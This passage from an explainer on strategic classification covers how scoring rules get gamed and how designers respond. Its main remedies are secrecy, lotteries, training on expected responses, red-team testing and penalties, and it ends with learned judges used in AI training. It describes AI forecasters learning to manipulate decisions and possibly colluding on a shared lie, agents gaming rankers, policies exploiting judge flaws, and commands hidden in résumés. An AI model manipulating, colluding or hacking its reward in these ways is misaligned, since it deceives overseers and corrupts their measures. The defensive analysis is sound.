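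In a simulation with eight possible decisions, Hudson deliberately trained forecasters so that they could learn to influence the decision-maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen decisions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation in forecasters that had already learned it.

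The proofs assume that both forecasters have the same information. The simulation relaxed this assumption slightly by making two copies of a model differ at random, which caused no problems. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends the method to simplified forecasts, with a second forecaster checking the first, and builds on the same result about forecasters with shared beliefs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers an alternative that needs only one forecaster. It adds an accuracy score to a measure of how well the decision turned out, so the designer has to specify what counts as a good outcome. Hudson's method does not require this.

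Joint scoring removes only the incentive that comes from the score. If both forecasters had learned a goal of their own that favoured ordinary care, they could tell the same lie and each score zero, just as they would if both were honest.

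## What can the designer of a ranking system do?

A designer can change how the score works by giving less weight to features that are easy to manipulate, choosing ranking functions that let publishers' strategies settle, or screening applicants on two tracks. A designer can also hide the rule, add randomness to it, train it on how agents will respond to it, test it against strong agents before release, or penalise gaming.

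### Hiding the rule

Designers often keep their ranking rules secret, and usually retrain them regularly as well. In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosing rules that were already designed to account for gaming lowered their accuracy by about 8%. Björkegren and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a designer would lose by publishing such a rule.

But hiding such a rule can backfire. Suppose the admissions office wants families with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to each family. The office therefore sets its threshold at 150, but keeps it secret. If families guess that the threshold is 149, those with between 100 and 149 books stop at 149, and the office rejects them all. If they guess 155, those with more than 105 buy enough to get in, and the office loses only those with between 100 and 105. Guessing one book too low does far more damage than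 guessing five too high, because every family that buys books to reach 149 falls short of the real threshold.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the accuracy lost by hiding a rule the *price of opacity*. They estimated it with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Simulated applicants saw a sample of past decisions, inferred a rule from them, and changed their features to satisfy it. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about four when applicants saw 4,096 decisions. Secrecy can also raise accuracy, since applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the lender's own mistakes.

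The loss arises because the lender sets its approval threshold as if applicants knew the rule. A lender who could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could allow for them, but secrecy makes those guesses harder to predict. Secrecy also favours people with well-informed friends. In one simulated case, the lender would have approved an applicant if she had changed nothing. Most of the people she knew had been refused loans, so she changed her features and was refused.

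Applicants may also learn from older versions of a rule, as when universities publish last year's cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compare this case with one where the designer publishes the current rule. In the worst case, the designer's mistakes can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that replaced it, that factor is 10. The result doesn't show how many mistakes a typical designer would make.

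*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers telling applicants part of the truth. In one of its examples, rescaled here, starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and only people who start with at least 190 are qualified. Acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 100 points. The best bar to publish is 200, but everyone who starts above 100 will then reach it, so only 55% of decisions are correct.

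Now suppose the bar is 200 but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 180. Someone with 185 would have to add 15 points to gain an extra 10% chance of getting in, which is worth only 10 points of effort, so they don't try. Someone with 192 needs only 8 more points, so they make the effort and get in. Someone with 150 raises their score to 180 and is rejected, and every decision is now correct.

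The designer could do just as well here by saying nothing, because applicants already believe that the bar is either 180 or 200. Partial disclosure helps if they also have other mistaken beliefs. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the bar is 50, and otherwise hold the same beliefs as before. Applicants between 190 and 195 would no longer try to reach 200, and accuracy would fall to 97.5%. If the designer ruled out 50, accuracy would return to 100%.

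This accuracy is bad for unqualified applicants, 45% of all applicants in the example, because they work towards a bar of 180 that doesn't exist. They would presumably stop once they noticed that nobody with 180 got in. The designer also has to know what applicants believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard when those beliefs can take any form.

Repeated decisions tend to reveal what a designer has not disclosed. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study a designer who publishes a list of possible fairness rules without saying which one is in force. They prove that applicants who keep learning from decisions come to believe that the correct rule is in force. In their model this is desirable because it helps qualified people get accepted.

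### What secrecy is worth against AI agents

People who can't see a scoring rule can sometimes make up for it with AI advice. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each person on how to divide their effort among features, without seeing the scoring rule. In most settings, their advice raised scores about as much as a standard formula that used the rule, and in two settings GPT-5's advice raised them more.

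These were familiar decisions, and a model can guess that less debt will help without seeing the lender's rule. An unfamiliar ranker may have quirks that an agent can't infer from general knowledge but can learn from feedback. The small Mistral agent, for example, learned to win ranking contests from the order of the pages alone, and it kept some of its advantage under other rankers.

Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on whose gaming it hinders. In the search engine example with equal numbers of novices and experts, the error at the best weight was 0.289. If secrecy halved everyone's gaming ability, the error would fall to 0.141. But if the experts had software that could infer the rule, secrecy might halve only the novices' ability. The variance in gaming ability would then rise from 1 to 1.56 and the error to 0.344, so the engine would do better to publish its rule.

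### Adding chance to the rule

Randomising decisions can make small manipulations not worth the effort, even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of a place. The next table compares a sharp cut-off with a lottery.

| Score | Chance of acceptance with a cut-off at 50 | Chance of acceptance with a lottery |
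|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 51 | 1 | 1 |

With the cut-off, an applicant at 49 can guarantee a place by giving up a third of its value. With the lottery, an extra point adds only a one-in-three chance of a place, which is worth exactly what the applicant gives up to get it, so nobody gains by gaming. But the lottery makes the wrong decision a third of the time for applicants at 49 and at 50.

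A fixed cut-off of 52 would make no mistakes, but qualified applicants at 50 and 51 would have to raise their scores. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort it demands of qualified people. If each score has the same number of applicants, the lottery does better than the cut-off on this measure. They prove that when there is one feature, and looking less qualified takes no effort, there is always an optimal rule that gives nobody a reason to change their score.

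Randomness can also improve accuracy when the designer can't raise the threshold far enough. In another of their examples, half the applicants have a feature of 2, the highest possible value, and are qualified. The other half have a feature of 1 and aren't. Moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of being accepted. Any rule without randomness gets at most half the decisions right. Accepting everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1 removes the reason to move and gets 75% right.

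The designer has to keep to the lottery despite the temptation to switch to a sharp cut-off, which would be more accurate once nobody is gaming. Braverman and Garg prove that a similar temptation exists for every random rule that beats the best fixed one. The law may also require employers or lenders to treat identical applicants identically. Software that makes it easy to apply repeatedly would also undermine the lottery, because an applicant with a score of 49 who could enter five times would have an 87% chance of getting in.

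Braverman and Garg suggest using noisier features, for example by restricting the information a college sees. A college can't easily go back on this, because it never receives the precise data. In some of their examples, noise improves accuracy and makes it more equal between groups that find gaming easier and groups that find it harder. But if nobody is gaming, noise can only make decisions worse.

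### Training on the expected response

A designer can also build people's reactions into the training of the model. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, do this by repeating four steps:

1. Take past cases for which the right decision is known.
2. Calculate how each person would change their features in response to the current model, given the value of acceptance and the cost of each change.
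3. Measure the model's errors on the changed features.
4. Adjust the model to reduce those errors, allowing for the effect of the adjustment on people's responses.

People's responses to a yes-or-no decision are hard to use in calculations, because a tiny change in the model can make someone suddenly start or stop gaming it. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve during training, so that ordinary gradient methods can estimate how responses will shift as the model changes.

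The method was tested on the Brazilian spam data that Hardt and colleagues had used. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 81% before gaming to about 54% after it, where guessing would have scored 50%. Training on the spammers' expected response brought accuracy back to about 80%. But the spammers in this test behaved exactly as the formula predicted, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when they behave differently.

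Accuracy can fall sharply when the formula is wrong. In one artificial problem, the designer assumed that changing features cost four times as much as it did. The model then got 74% of cases right, compared with nearly 100% when the designer knew the true costs. Preparing for the worst case within a range of possible costs raised accuracy to 91%. In another problem, two features always moved together, but the designer assumed that people could change one without the other. Accuracy was 52%, compared with 89% when the designer ignored gaming. Podimata adds that the method has no theoretical guarantees and relies on smoothing that real decisions often don't allow.

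The smoothing method also works only if the model is linear in the features that people can change. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) approximate how people respond to more complex models, such as neural networks. The 2026 paper reports better accuracy under simulated gaming on several real datasets.

Some researchers have tried to predict agents' behaviour more realistically. Lv and colleagues, who described over-defence and under-defence, train models on responses shaped by psychological biases. Jagadeesan and colleagues model imperfect responses and show that a designer can estimate this model from data about individuals, and so choose a rule without first trying it on the public.

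A designer could use language models instead of the formula to generate the expected responses. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the models' advice produced average gains close to the formula's, but it varied more from person to person and spread effort more evenly across features. A designer who relied on the formula might therefore predict the average correctly but misjudge individuals. The study kept its scoring rules fixed, so it didn't test whether training on a language model's responses would produce a better rule.

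### Testing under pressure

A designer can let strong agents attack the ranker before release instead of predicting how agents will respond. The Kenyan experiment did something similar by paying people to change how they used their phones. Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length easier to change than the variation in call length. A designer could hardly have measured these differences from ordinary phone records.

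For a search engine or a hiring tool, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose a fresh set of pages or applications, and record their scores.
2. Have people who can't see the scores rate each item on the target, such as usefulness to a reader.
3. Let several kinds of agent rewrite the items to rank higher, with the feedback that real agents would have. Give them different limits, such as 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts.
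4. Have people rate the rewritten items, including a separate sample of those that now rank near the top.
5. Find the number of attempts beyond which scores keep rising but ratings don't.

The designer needs control groups to interpret the results, because rewriting may also make items better. Suppose a test produced these average changes:

| Treatment | Change in score | Change in people's ratings |
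|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten to be more useful, with no feedback from the ranker | +5 | +4 |
| Rewritten to rank higher | +10 | +4 |

The ranking feedback raised the score by five points but did not raise the ratings, so those five points look like gaming. The designer could rate the unchanged items twice to see how much the ratings vary by chance. As in the CHASE simulation, the designer could also add a group with as much rewriting but randomly chosen goals, which would show the effect of rewriting in general.

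The second measure can become a target too. A designer who tests many versions of a ranker and keeps the one with the best ratings will overestimate how good it is, because some of its success is luck. The same happens when a developer publishes only its best leaderboard result. Testing the chosen version again on new items corrects for this. Retesting doesn't help if the designer has gradually built a ranker that appeals to the raters' biases, so some checks should play no part in choosing or training the ranker. Replacing the raters with a language model is risky, because it may miss the same flaws as the ranker. People can also miss a false claim that is stated confidently, so some ratings should include checking facts against sources.

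A test like this finds only the weaknesses that its agents can exploit. Stronger agents may appear after release, so the designer has to repeat the test.

### Penalising gaming

Search companies also publish rules and demote or remove pages that break them. In March 2024, Google added a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The rule covers pages written by people or AI, and it doesn't ban AI writing itself. It therefore wouldn't apply to a publisher who tests hundreds of AI drafts and publishes only the one that ranks best.

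Google said the following month that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is Google's own figure. It also includes the effects of changes to the ranking system, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the spam rules.

In theory, penalties can both discourage gaming and let a search engine give good pages more credit. Suppose the engine in the running example inspects pages at random, and an owner expects to lose 0.3 points for each unit of inflation. An owner with gaming ability g then inflates by g(w − 0.3) instead of gw. If the variance in gaming ability is 1, the best weight w rises from 0.590 to 0.697, and the engine's error falls from 0.289 to 0.168.

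The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise inflation. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pages break the rules, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest pages. It will flag 90 pages that break the rules and 45 that don't, so a third of the penalties will be mistakes. An appeals process would reduce the harm, but it takes staff time, and AI tools can write appeals as easily as they write pages.

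Designers can sometimes block a manipulation without judging anyone's motives. Roy and colleagues stopped most commands hidden in résumés by separating the résumés from the employer's instructions. This works because a screener should never follow commands in a résumé. A well-chosen statistic is harder to block this way because it can be either padding or useful evidence.

### Which remedies suit a learned judge?

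Keeping a learned judge's instructions secret offers little protection when its scores are used to train another model. That model doesn't need to read the instructions, because the training algorithm adjusts it in response to the scores. A second judge that plays no part in training can still be useful as a check.

Adding random noise to one judge's scores doesn't help much, since the noise averages out over many answers. Choosing at random between different judges can help if they have different flaws. Suppose one judge accepts a certain kind of worthless answer 90% of the time and two others accept it 10% of the time. If the developer picks one of the three at random for each answer, worthless answers of this kind earn a reward about 37% of the time. If all three judges accepted them 90% of the time, picking at random would not lower the rate.

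A developer can enforce rules more easily than a search company can, because the developer can inspect every answer and refuse to reward known tricks. But in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one flaw delayed exploitation only briefly before it resumed through another.

Training on the expected response is more promising for a judge than for a public ranking. The developer sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it doesn't have to guess how strongly gaming is discouraged, and it can observe how the policy changes. It can then collect people's verdicts on the new answers and retrain the judge on them. Those verdicts have to be reliable, or the judge will learn the raters' mistakes.

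Testing under pressure also carries over well to AI training. A developer can train a disposable copy of the policy against the judge for longer than it plans to train the real one, and have people grade the answers along the way. An exposure audit takes less effort and is a useful first check, but it covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, while training the disposable copy may reveal new ones.
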